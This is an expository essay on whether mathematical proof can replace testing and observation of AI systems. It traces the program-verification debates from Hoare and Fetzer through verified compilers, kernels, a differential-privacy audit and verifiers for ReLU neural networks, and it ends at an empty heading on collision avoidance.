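# Can mathematical analysis of an AI system replace observing it?

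## What it would mean to replace observation with proof

Like any computer program, an AI system can be described completely by its rules and numbers. Engineers still learn most of what they know about these systems by running them. They ask a language model questions and grade the answers, or they watch a system in use and log its failures. But from a complete description of a program, one can sometimes prove what it will do on every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. Computer scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about how far such proofs could replace running programs. The question matters in practice for AI because a test has to produce a dangerous failure, at least in a laboratory, to reveal it, while a proof could rule the failure out beforehand.

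### One small program

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) uses a program named SUM, which adds three whole numbers, A, B and C, in a slightly roundabout way. The program sets X to A + B, then Y to B + C, then Z to X + Y − B, and returns Z.

Running SUM on the inputs 1, 3 and 5 sets X to 4, Y to 8 and Z to 9, which is the right sum, but doesn't show what happens on other inputs. Symbolic execution, the technique King was proposing, carries out the same steps with letters in place of numbers. With inputs a, b and c, X becomes a + b, Y becomes b + c, and Z becomes (a + b) + (b + c) − b, which is a + b + c. This single pass shows that SUM gives the right sum for any three whole numbers.

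If the programmer had forgotten to subtract B in the last step, the program would still return the correct sum, 6, for the inputs 1, 0 and 5. It would also pass every other test in which B is 0. Working through the program with letters instead of numbers reveals the error, because the result is a + 2b + c instead of a + b + c.

Formal analysis means deriving statements about a system from a mathematical description of it, by proof or calculation, without running the system on samples. The working with letters is an example. Observation means learning about a system by running it or watching it in use, and includes tests, experiments and monitoring. A proof also needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property the system is meant to have. For SUM, the specification might be "for all whole numbers A, B and C, the output equals A + B + C".

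For anything much longer than SUM, people leave the search for a proof to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a system meets a specification. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness is a one-sided guarantee, since a sound verifier may still fail to prove something true. (One that answered "not proved" to every question would be perfectly sound and of no use to anybody.)

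### Neural networks, their weights and their design

Most current AI systems have at their core a neural network, which is a very long formula made of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a separate number, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. Each layer of units passes its output to the next. The multipliers, and a few constants that the units add, are the network's weights. Large language models have billions of them.

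A single unit can illustrate how to prove something from a network's weights. Suppose the unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights 2 and −1. It computes 2x₁ − x₂ and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the output cannot exceed 2, because 2x₁ is at most 2 and subtracting x₂ cannot increase it. This proves the limit for infinitely many inputs without running the unit.

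Training produces these numbers, so programmers don't pick them by hand. It usually starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs fall short of some objective, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this many times. People choose the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the training objective, the training procedure and the data beforehand. The architecture and the trained weights together determine what the network computes.

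A proof may concern the trained network or the design. The bound of 2 holds for a unit with the weights 2 and −1. If training had ended at 3 and −1, the design would be the same but the bound would be false, since the inputs 1 and 0 would give 3. So a proof from the weights holds for one network, and further training can invalidate it. A proof about the design would cover more networks. It might show that any network a given training procedure produces, from a certain amount and kind of data, will very probably err on fewer than one new case in a hundred. Researchers could complete such a proof before training any network.

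### The argument from full specification

The case for doing without observation rests on four premises.

1. The system is a completely specified mathematical object: its rules and its numbers are all there to write down.
2. Its behaviour follows from that description and its inputs.
3. People can derive what follows by available means, without running the system.
4. The properties that people care about have formal statements.

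If all four premises hold, formal analysis can replace observation. This is the argument from full specification. "Specification" here means the complete description of the system mentioned in premise 1. Premise 4 is about specifications in a narrower sense, statements of what the system ought to do.

SUM meets all four premises, provided its whole numbers can be arbitrarily large. A trained network seems to meet the first two equally well. Its weights are much harder to read than SUM's four lines, but they are just as complete a description. Unlike the first two premises, which concern what the description determines, premise 3 concerns what people can find out from it. The digits of a huge calculation, for example, may be fully determined but impossible in practice for anyone to work out. Eden (2007) even concludes, in *Three paradigms of computer science*, that all but the most trivial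 programs have properties that only experiments can establish.

Premise 4 has its own difficulty, because people can clearly describe what they want from a program without having a formula for it. Eden's examples include translating French into English, detecting whether a certain person's face appears in a picture, and not causing the space shuttle to explode. This problem is worse for neural networks than for ordinary software, since engineers often train on examples because nobody could write out the wanted behaviour as a rule. Narrower properties, like the bound on the single unit above, do have formal statements, so the premise may hold for some of what people care about and fail for the rest.

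### Deduction from the text, or experiment

In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare called programming "an exact science" in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. He wrote that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal every property of the program and everything that will happen when it runs in a given environment. This comes very close to stating the first three premises, but "in principle" is weaker than the "available means" of premise 3, and the environment has to be given, which is easier for a payroll program than for a system that talks to strangers. Hoare put the view more boldly in 1986, in a passage that Eden quotes. He wrote that computers are "mathematical machines" and that logic suffices to deduce every detail of their behaviour with certainty.

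The 1969 paper backed the claim with a method. Hoare's notation P {Q} R means that if the statement P is true before the program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. With a few axioms and rules, one can then build a proof about a whole program from proofs about its parts. Loops, which repeat a group of steps until some condition fails, are harder. Because the number of repetitions depends on the input, there are endlessly many cases, and following every path with letters, as with SUM, may never end. Hoare dealt with loops by finding a statement that every repetition leaves true.

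His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program begins with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it takes y away from r and adds 1 to q. To divide 17 by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q climbs to 3. The statement that stays true throughout is

x = r + y × q.

The equation x = r + y × q holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. It still holds after each repetition, which subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y. So whenever the program finishes, r and q are the remainder and quotient that division should give, for all nonnegative whole numbers and however many repetitions it took.

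The theorem applies only when the program finishes. If y is 0, subtracting it never makes r smaller, so the program runs forever and the theorem is still true. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program stops, and he described the property he had proved as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Even for a program of a few lines, then, a valid proof can leave out something that any user would want to know and that anyone who ran the program with y set to 0 would notice.

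Six years later, Newell and Simon, who had worked on AI programs for some twenty years, gave what is now the classic statement of the opposing view in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They described computer science as an empirical discipline, like astronomy, economics and geology, whose methods also fit poorly with the textbook picture of an experiment. "Each new program that is built is an experiment", they said, and people learn from it by watching how it behaves. They thought the phenomena surrounding computers were "deep and obscure" and needed much experimentation.

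In the same passage, Newell and Simon insist that programs are not black boxes, since people designed them and can open them up. Their example is a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, whose designers hope it won't be swamped by the number of possible steps. If that hope fails, they said, people can find the flaw by reading the program in light of a few runs, without building a hundred copies and collecting statistics. Their kind of experiment therefore already includes a fair amount of analysis.

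The two positions conflict less than their slogans suggest. Newell and Simon could accept Hoare's claim about what a program's text determines and still hold that people mostly learn what a program does by running it. Hoare wanted to know whether a program does what its author intended, whereas Newell and Simon wanted to know what it takes for a machine to act intelligently, and they had no specification of that to check a program against. They also remarked that designers can foresee all the variations in the environment when a task is narrow, but that this changes as people make computers their agents in the natural world. That remark applies much better to present-day AI systems than to most software of 1975.

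### Three senses of "replace"

In the strongest sense, proof would replace observation if nobody needed to run the system to know what it will do. The argument from full specification is meant to support this kind of replacement. More modestly, proof might reduce the need for observation by settling some properties and leaving others to testing. Or analysis might only show observers where to look.

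Hoare himself came to reject the strongest sense of replacement. Looking back after forty years, he wrote in *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009): "My basic mistake was to set up proof in opposition to testing". He had expected testing to become less and less effective as programs grew, but had not seen that a strict testing regime drives careless programmers out of the profession and keeps the rest attentive. He now regarded proof and testing as mutually supporting ways to accumulate evidence, and he added that verification cannot protect against a mistake in the specification.

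His reason applies only partly to AI. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights of a neural network, so there is no line-by-line author for tests to discipline, though they may well discipline the people who chose the design. The point about mistaken specifications applies fully to AI.

Both weaker senses have examples. Proof can do some jobs that testing does badly. Hackers exploit flaws that, in Hoare's judgement, "no reasonable test strategy could ever remove", and he thought only automatic analysis of the program text could reach them. Proof can also direct observation. King pointed out that each completed path in a symbolic execution has at least one ordinary input that follows it, so a tester can choose one input for each path instead of picking inputs blindly. When Hoare joined Microsoft's research laboratory in 1999, he found programmers using assertions, the statements about variables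 on which his proofs depended, for a purpose he had not foreseen. They left the assertions in the program during overnight tests so that an error would set off an alarm close to where it occurred.

### When a run is also a derivation

The distinction between analysis and observation is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In the earlier run of SUM on 1, 3 and 5, X is 1 + 3 = 4, Y is 3 + 5 = 8, and Z is 4 + 8 − 3 = 9. Each step follows from the program's text and the rules of arithmetic, so the record of the run is a proof that SUM returns 9 on these inputs. The same is true of any deterministic program, one whose inputs fix its output. So running such a program and observing the result seems to be a form of deduction rather than an alternative to it.

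Philosophers of science have argued over a similar question about computer simulations. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) divide the sources of knowledge into discovery, which requires contact with the world, and inference, which transforms what people already know. They classify computer simulations as inference. A physicist can work out the swing of a pendulum with pencil and paper, or have a computer add up its motion over thousands of tiny intervals. Both results follow from the same equation, but the computer takes more and simpler steps.

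Beisbart and Norton extend the claim to simulations that use random numbers. One of their examples estimates π/4, about 0.7854, by averaging the values of a formula at random points. In one series of runs, 100 points gave 0.8163 and 10,000 points gave 0.7851. The answer has a statistical error, but on their account it is still a conclusion from assumptions and not a discovery about the world. Estimating a network's average output from randomly drawn inputs is the same kind of calculation.

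Their argument concerns simulations of something else, such as a pendulum, whereas a test of an AI system runs the system itself. Such a test meets their own definition of an experiment, which is setting up or interfering with a system and then watching what happens. A test run is therefore both an arithmetical derivation about one input and an observation of what a particular computer did.

Coverage is one of the two main differences that remain between observation and proof. Running SUM on every possible input would amount to a proof by cases. But if each input is a 32-bit number, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, which would take some 2.5 trillion years to run at a billion per second. The algebraic proof takes four lines. Unless tests cover every input, passing them doesn't prove that the program is correct on the untested ones.

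The other is the difference between the abstract program and the physical machine. Eden separates the program as a script, an inert sequence of symbols, from the program as a process, which happens in time and has causes and effects. King's derivation concerns the script and assumes whole numbers of any size. Real machines have a largest number, and Hoare listed three things that may happen when a calculation exceeds it: the program never completes, the result stays at the maximum, or the count starts again from zero. He illustrated them with a toy machine that has only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. If SUM runs on such a machine with the inputs 0, 2 and 0, X and Y are both 2, and their sum is too large. If the program cannot complete the step, there is no answer. If the result stays at 3, subtracting B leaves 1, which is wrong. If the count starts again, 2 + 2 gives 0, and subtracting B wraps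 back around to 2, which happens to be right.

Hoare's remedy was to extend the proof to the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and then to the circuits, leaving "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The philosopher James Fetzer later argued that proof could never establish the correctness of a program on a physical machine. With the toy machine, at least, somebody has to find out which of the three behaviours it has, and they could do so with a single run on 0, 2 and 0.

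## A proof about a program and the machine that runs it

According to premise 1, an AI system is a completely specified mathematical object. This is true of SUM's four lines of text, but a computer running SUM is a physical object. In 1988, Fetzer used this difference to argue against program verification, which means proving programs correct. If his argument works, it applies to all software, including neural networks.

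### Fetzer's argument

In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) took the aim of the field to be a mathematical guarantee of how a program will perform. He argued that deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms. A program in a computer's memory is part of a physical system and causes things to happen. People can know what a physical cause will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a machine executes it, and that verification as a completely reliable method "is not even a theoretical possibility".

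This argument applies to SUM as much as to an operating system, regardless of how long the program is or how hard the proof is. A memory fault could make SUM return the wrong total even though the algebra is valid.

Many people in the field were furious about Fetzer's article. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. They wrote that he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee, and that many technical papers carefully stated the limits of their proofs. They added that researchers already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware as well as to programs in high-level languages.

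Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare's account of verification, so his target was a straw man only if Hoare's position was one. He also made his argument harder to dismiss by distinguishing "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to causal systems, from "relative" verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. Compilers and circuits are causal systems too, so extending the proofs to them doesn't avoid the problem.

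Hoare qualified his claims more than Fetzer suggested. His 1969 remark about the electronics had already made an exception for the physical machine. People tended to quote his bolder 1986 passage, about computers as mathematical machines, without what followed, which the mathematician Richard Dudley supplied in a letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Hoare had gone on to call his claims "general philosophical and moral principles" and to admit that "all the actual evidence is against them".

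### The model and the machine

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise thought both sides were dealing with an old puzzle about how mathematics can apply to the physical world. He said that people prove theorems about a mathematical model, and the theorems correspond to facts about the world to the extent that the model fits. Usually nobody can prove that it fits, and the evidence is that its predictions keep coming true. Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it represents. He thought Fetzer's opponents were more prone to this fallacy than Fetzer was, at least about computers.

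Barwise nevertheless rejected Fetzer's pessimism. If a gap between model and world made proof pointless for programs, it would do the same for every other use of mathematics in science and engineering. A comparison that the computer scientists Rival and Yi drew, and that *Software is infrastructure* (2025) repeats, gives program analysis the role in software that Newtonian mechanics has in the design of machines and buildings. Barwise thought the position of computing was better than average, because people build computers and understand fairly well how a stored program brings about a computation. (He was much less hopeful about mathematical models of a computer's users and surroundings.)

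In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) makes much the same distinction as Eden did between script and process, but calls the mathematical object the "program" and what a machine executes the "code". According to Hähnle, Fetzer showed that nobody can verify code, then wrongly inferred that nobody can verify programs.

The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Fetzer used "algorithm" for the abstract thing and "program" for the physical one, and he accepted proofs about algorithms. In Hähnle's terms, both men hold that people can prove things about programs but not about code. They disagree about how much the gap between the two matters. Hähnle thinks it matters little in practice, because the tools that turn a program into running code introduce very few errors and because memory and communication links have their own error correction. Those are good reasons, but they support the proof with observations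 of how compilers and memory chips have behaved.

Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who claims that formal verification lets people abandon testing completely. Paulson, who works on verification himself, doesn't make that claim. But it is part of the argument from full specification in its strongest form, so Fetzer's objection applies to that argument, even if it doesn't apply to most of the people who were angry with him.

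### The trusted base

A proof about a real system therefore shows only that the system will meet its specification if certain other things are right. The trusted base is everything that must be right but that the proof does not cover.

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and an early advocate of program proofs, listed the usual ways a program can fail despite a proof that it is correct. The machine may break down. The manual may describe the machine wrongly, so that the proof concerns instructions the hardware doesn't have. The compiler may mistranslate the program. The software that checks the proof may contain an error. The specification may not describe what the customer wanted, a large problem that is discussed separately later.

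If the proof is valid whenever every item in the trusted base is right, the system can violate its specification only when at least one item is wrong. The chance of a violation is therefore no larger than the sum of the chances that each item is wrong. If there are five items and each has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, the chance that there is any input on which the system violates its specification is at most one in 200. The bound covers every input because of the proof, but the figure of one in a thousand has to come from somewhere else, and for a chip or a compiler it mostly comes from experience.

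Further proofs can shrink the trusted base. If somebody proves the compiler correct, it no longer has to be trusted, but a mathematical description of the processor's instructions does, because the new proof relies on one. Proofs about the processor's design can then replace some of that description. But the trusted base will always include a claim that some physical object behaves as its description requires, and nobody can prove that from the description. Fetzer's argument still holds on this point. Proofs remain useful, but anyone who relies on one needs to know what the trusted base contains. While Fetzer's article was still being debated, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) compared what researchers could verify about hardware and software with the claims people sometimes made about it.

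### A correct proof of a broken program

An error in the trusted base can go unnoticed for decades, even for a program of a dozen lines. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the value could be. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and checks the entry midway between them. If that entry is too small, the program moves low to just above the middle, and if it is too large, the program moves high to just below the middle.

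The proof follows Hoare's method for loops. Throughout the loop, if the value is in the list, it lies between low and high, inclusive. The midpoint is (low + high)/2, rounded down, and for whole numbers this is never below low or above high. The program therefore always looks at a real entry, and every step shrinks the range, so the search must end.

Jon Bentley printed such a proof in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls* and also tested the program. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that the program was broken. Bloch had made the same error in the version he wrote for Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

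The fault is in the addition. Java stores an ordinary whole number in 32 bits, and the largest is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In a very long list, low might be 1,200,000,000 and high 1,500,000,000. Both numbers fit, but their sum, 2,700,000,000, is too large. Java's arithmetic wraps around by subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296, which gives −1,594,967,296. Half of that is −797,483,648. The program then tries to read the entry at that negative position, and Java stops it with an error. In C, the consequences are unpredictable.

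One of Bloch's repairs computes the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2. In the example, high − low is 300,000,000, and adding half of that to low gives 1,350,000,000, the correct midpoint. No intermediate result exceeds high, so none can overflow. The repaired formula equals the original in ordinary algebra, so a proof about mathematical whole numbers applies equally to both.

Bloch's first fix for C also needed correcting. It relied on what happens when the sum of two signed numbers overflows, and a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves that result undefined. Bloch corrected the line in 2008 and joked that now we know the program is correct.

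Bloch concluded that a program must be tested as well as proved correct. But Bentley had tested his program, and his tests missed the error too. The error can appear only when a list has at least 2³⁰ entries, roughly a billion, which Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s. To illustrate the difficulty, Paulson writes that an experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car will handle on a steep hill, but software is like a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

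An attempt to prove the program correct for 32-bit numbers would have failed at the faulty line. The midpoint is only certain to be a valid position if low + high is at most 2,147,483,647, and nothing in the program ensures that. The mistake was to model the program's numbers as unlimited whole numbers, and people still do this for convenience. Hähnle notes that most verification tools let their users reason this way, even though it is generally incorrect, because exact descriptions of wraparound arithmetic are awkward to write and harder to prove things about. Proofs about neural networks have a similar problem when they treat numbers as exact but the computer rounds them.

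### Who checks the proof

Bentley's proof was short enough for thousands of readers to follow, and they missed the problem too. Their oversight is relevant to an older objection to program verification that did not concern physical machines.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that people believe a mathematical proof because other mathematicians have tried to break it. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it. Many proofs fail this scrutiny. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. In a more recent case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged their proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof.

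De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs never go through this process because nobody would willingly read them. Such proofs are long and shallow, and in an example they imagined, a 300-line program comes with a 20,000-line verification. Each proof also concerns a single program, so a reader gains nothing to use elsewhere. Programmers would have to accept it on blind faith. De Millo and colleagues also expected that a verifier would always return "NOT VERIFIED" for a real program.

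The main reply is machine checking, in which a program checks that every step of a proof follows from explicit rules. Nobody has to read the 20,000 lines, but people do have to read the theorem and its assumptions and trust the checker. The social process that De Millo and colleagues valued can then concentrate on the checker, a single program that many people use for many proofs.

One objection is that the checker also needs a proof, which needs another checker, and so on without end. McCarthy answered that the checker is a single, widely used program, so it justifies a great deal of human effort, and that people can also run it on a proof of its own correctness. He granted that this is not conclusive in principle, but thought errors in the checker were unlikely to take exactly the form that would make it wrongly approve itself. People must still trust the checker, but that is a much smaller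 worry than trusting a new, unread proof for every program.

Machine checking has also spread to mathematics. Thomas Hales and colleagues used it to verify a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Hähnle cites their work to argue that checking mathematical arguments is not purely social.

Other arguments in the 1979 paper have held up better. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that real programs change constantly, and that a proof about one version may not help with another that differs by a single line. A machine can recheck an old proof in minutes, but people often have to repair it when it fails. They also argued that a programmer who saw the message "VERIFIED" would know that the program matched its specification, but not within what limits it would work or what would happen beyond them. The designers of one language for verified programs had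 left out special provisions for errors on the ground that errors should not occur, which reminded De Millo and colleagues of the *Titanic*. In *Discussion About Proving—Again*, Lipton (2022) still maintained that correctness for real systems is terribly complex and that mathematical proof is not suited to huge, complicated statements.

### Where the bugs are in verified software

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues could write that nobody had verified a single working system. Working systems have since been verified, and researchers have looked for errors in them.

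The largest search, described by Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues (2011) in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers using Csmith, a tool the researchers built to write random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, so the researchers didn't need to know the correct output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

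One of the compilers was CompCert. Xavier Leroy and colleagues had written a machine-checked proof that most of it was correct. Csmith found errors in CompCert, but all were outside what the proof covered. Some were in the front end, the part that first reads the C text, which was unverified at the time. Others came from the mathematical description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, much as Bentley's proof omitted the limit on whole numbers. After these errors were fixed, Csmith found no mistranslations in the version then under development in about six years of processor time, a result no other compiler in the study matched.

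Part of the difference may be because CompCert performs fewer optimisations than its best-known rivals, and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Csmith also couldn't show that no errors remained. But many of the errors in the other compilers were in the middle stages of translation. The proof covered those stages in CompCert, and Csmith found no errors there.

Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined a harder kind of software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when messages get lost and machines crash. The researchers read the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, tested them, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

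They found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. All 16 were therefore in the trusted base. Bugs there can still crash a server, but knowing where they occurred helps people who test such systems decide where to look.

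The seL4 kernel shows how developers can act on that knowledge. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every other program's access to the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, does what an abstract specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the processor's cache management were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions, including, for certain processors, the assumption that the compiler was correct.

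The seL4 developers still test the kernel. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, timing and performance, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Paulson interprets the evidence as showing that people do not find bugs in verified code itself. The Csmith and distributed-systems studies are consistent with that interpretation, though both could report only the bugs that their methods found.

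### A bug that a proof found

Observation has also missed errors in widely used software. Tim Peters wrote the sorting routine TimSort for the language Python in 2002. Java and Android later adopted it, and it ran on a vast number of devices. De Gouw, Rot, de Boer and colleagues (2015) tried to prove the Java version correct with a verifier named KeY. They couldn't because the code contained a bug, which they reported in *OpenJDK's java.utils.Collection.sort() is broken*.

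TimSort finds stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It keeps a row of the lengths of runs waiting to be merged, and is supposed to ensure that each length is greater than the sum of the next two. When this rule holds, the lengths grow quickly from the end of the row to the beginning, so even a huge list has few runs waiting at any time. The Java version relied on this to decide how much space to reserve for the row.

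Suppose the waiting runs have lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20. The rule holds, since 120 is greater than 105 and 80 is greater than 45. Now a run of length 30 arrives. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20 into one of 45, which leaves

120, 80, 45, 30.

The program checks the end of the row again, finds that 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and stops. But 120 is now less than 80 + 45, so the rule has failed one place further back than the program checks. If this happens often enough, the row outgrows the space reserved for it and the program crashes. De Gouw and colleagues constructed a list of about 67 million entries that crashed Java's version. They then changed the program to check one place further back and proved that the corrected version maintains the rule.

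Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal this error, because the crash requires a long list with its runs in a particular arrangement. The proof attempt exposed it because the rule had to hold after every possible merge, including merges that no real list had yet caused. The researchers could then confirm the error by running the program and watching it crash.

### An audit of a privacy proof

In machine learning, the best-known proofs about training concern privacy. A trained network may reveal something about the people whose records it learned from. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much it can reveal about any one record. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

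P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, training produces any given result with nearly the same probability with or without the record, so nobody who sees the trained network can tell with much confidence whether the record was used. Training procedures usually achieve this by limiting the influence of each record and adding random noise. The value of ε then follows, by proof, from the amount of noise.

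In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis, Steinke and colleagues audited a published method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 0.00001 for a network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 networks on a standard set of images and another 100,000 on the same set with one altered image added. They then used a simple test on each network to guess whether its training data had included the altered image.

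The test returned "yes" for about 0.17% of the networks trained without the image. The claimed guarantee allowed the rate for networks trained with it to be at most e^0.21, or about 1.23, times as high, which is about 0.22%. The actual rate was about 4.9%. After allowing for chance, the researchers concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that ε was at least 2.79, which permits one probability to be about 16 times the other. The method added too little noise because of a mistake about how much a single record could change the quantity to which the noise was added.

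Running the training procedure refuted a claim that had supposedly been proved, much as a single run with a very long list refutes the claim that Bentley's program always works. But the audit could not have replaced a correct proof, because the definition covers every pair of data sets and every set of results, and the researchers tried only one pair and one kind of test. If the test had failed to distinguish the two groups of networks, ε might still have been far above 0.21, because a better test or a different image might have succeeded.

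## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Premise 3 requires deriving a system's behaviour without running it. For trained neural networks, the most developed tools for this are verifiers, which try to prove that a property holds for every input in some region. They can now settle many questions about networks with thousands or millions of weights, though most of those questions concern small regions of input.

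### Searching for a counterexample

A unit that replaces a negative total with zero, like the one in the first section, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols, ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. A ReLU is active when its total is positive, and passes that total on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. In either state the unit only multiplies by constants and adds, so if we know which units are active, we can write the whole network as one linear formula.

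A verifier translates the network into a list of conditions. Each unit has one variable for its total and another for its output. One condition links the total to the outputs of the previous layer, and another requires the output to equal ReLU(total). The verifier then adds the conditions that the input lies in the region being checked and that the property is false. If some set of values meets every condition, it contains a counterexample, an input on which the network violates the property. If no values meet all the conditions, the property holds throughout the region.

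The property that researchers check most often is local robustness, which means that tiny changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Suppose a network sorts images by giving each class a score and choosing the class with the highest. Write f(x, j) for the score of class j on image x, and let x₀ be an image that the network puts in class c. For a small number ε, the network is locally robust at x₀ if

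f(x, c) > f(x, j)

for every other class j and every image x whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x₀. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. With ε = 1/255, each value can move up one step, move down one step or stay put. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it can have as many as 3^3,072 such neighbours, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Nobody could test them all, but a proof covers them. It doesn't cover the neighbours of any other image, though, and it doesn't show that c is the right class.

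### Bounds and cases

Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The fastest way to bound y is to bound each unit separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are sound, because y never leaves them, but loose, because y never exceeds 1. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, and bounding the units separately ignores that this is impossible. A verifier with only these bounds must return "unknown" when checking whether y always stays below 1.5, although the property holds.

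Splitting on the sign of x recovers the lost information. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and y equals x, which is between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y equals −x, which is also between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true range of y is 0 to 1.

Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure automatically. The verifier first computes bounds. If they don't settle whether the property holds, it picks a unit that could be either active or inactive and computes separate bounds for each case. It drops every case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again, until no case is left or it finds a counterexample. With k undecided units, there are up to 2^k combinations of states, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

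A verifier rarely has to check every combination. The small network has two undecided units, which would give four combinations, but the sign of x decides both units, so only two cases need checking. Better bounds can remove the need to split into cases at all. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1. The most successful verifiers carry linear bounds like these through the network layer by layer and split only where the bounds remain too loose.

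### What NP-completeness implies

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here the solution is a counterexample, and checking it means running the network once. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a method that solved this one quickly in all cases would also solve thousands of famously hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

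A network that encodes a logic puzzle shows why verification can be difficult. Suppose the inputs A, B and C are 1 for true and 0 for false. The statement "A or B or not C" is false only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. If the network has one such unit for each statement in the puzzle, the outputs add up to 0 only when every statement is true. (Further units can reject inputs other than 0 and 1.) A verifier that could always tell quickly whether any inputs make the sum 0 could quickly solve every such puzzle, and these puzzles are a standard NP-complete problem.

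The theorem shows that, in the worst case, no verifier can be fast on every network unless a fast method exists for every problem in NP. It doesn't show that the networks people train are among the hard ones. A verifier can still handle any ReLU network in principle, because the number of cases is finite, whereas no method can settle certain questions about programs in general.

Verifiers can solve even the puzzles when they are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 of them, encoded as networks with up to 100 inputs. A puzzle with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles, with an average time limit of less than two minutes per puzzle.

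Reluplex, a verifier built by Katz and colleagues, delays splitting as long as possible. They illustrated it on the same two-unit network by asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and repairs one violated condition at a time. It raises the network's output to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to match. That unit now has a total of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5 as well. This forces x to be 0.5. The second unit's total becomes −0.5, so its output of 0 is still correct. All the conditions now hold, and Reluplex has found a suitable x without splitting.

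### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

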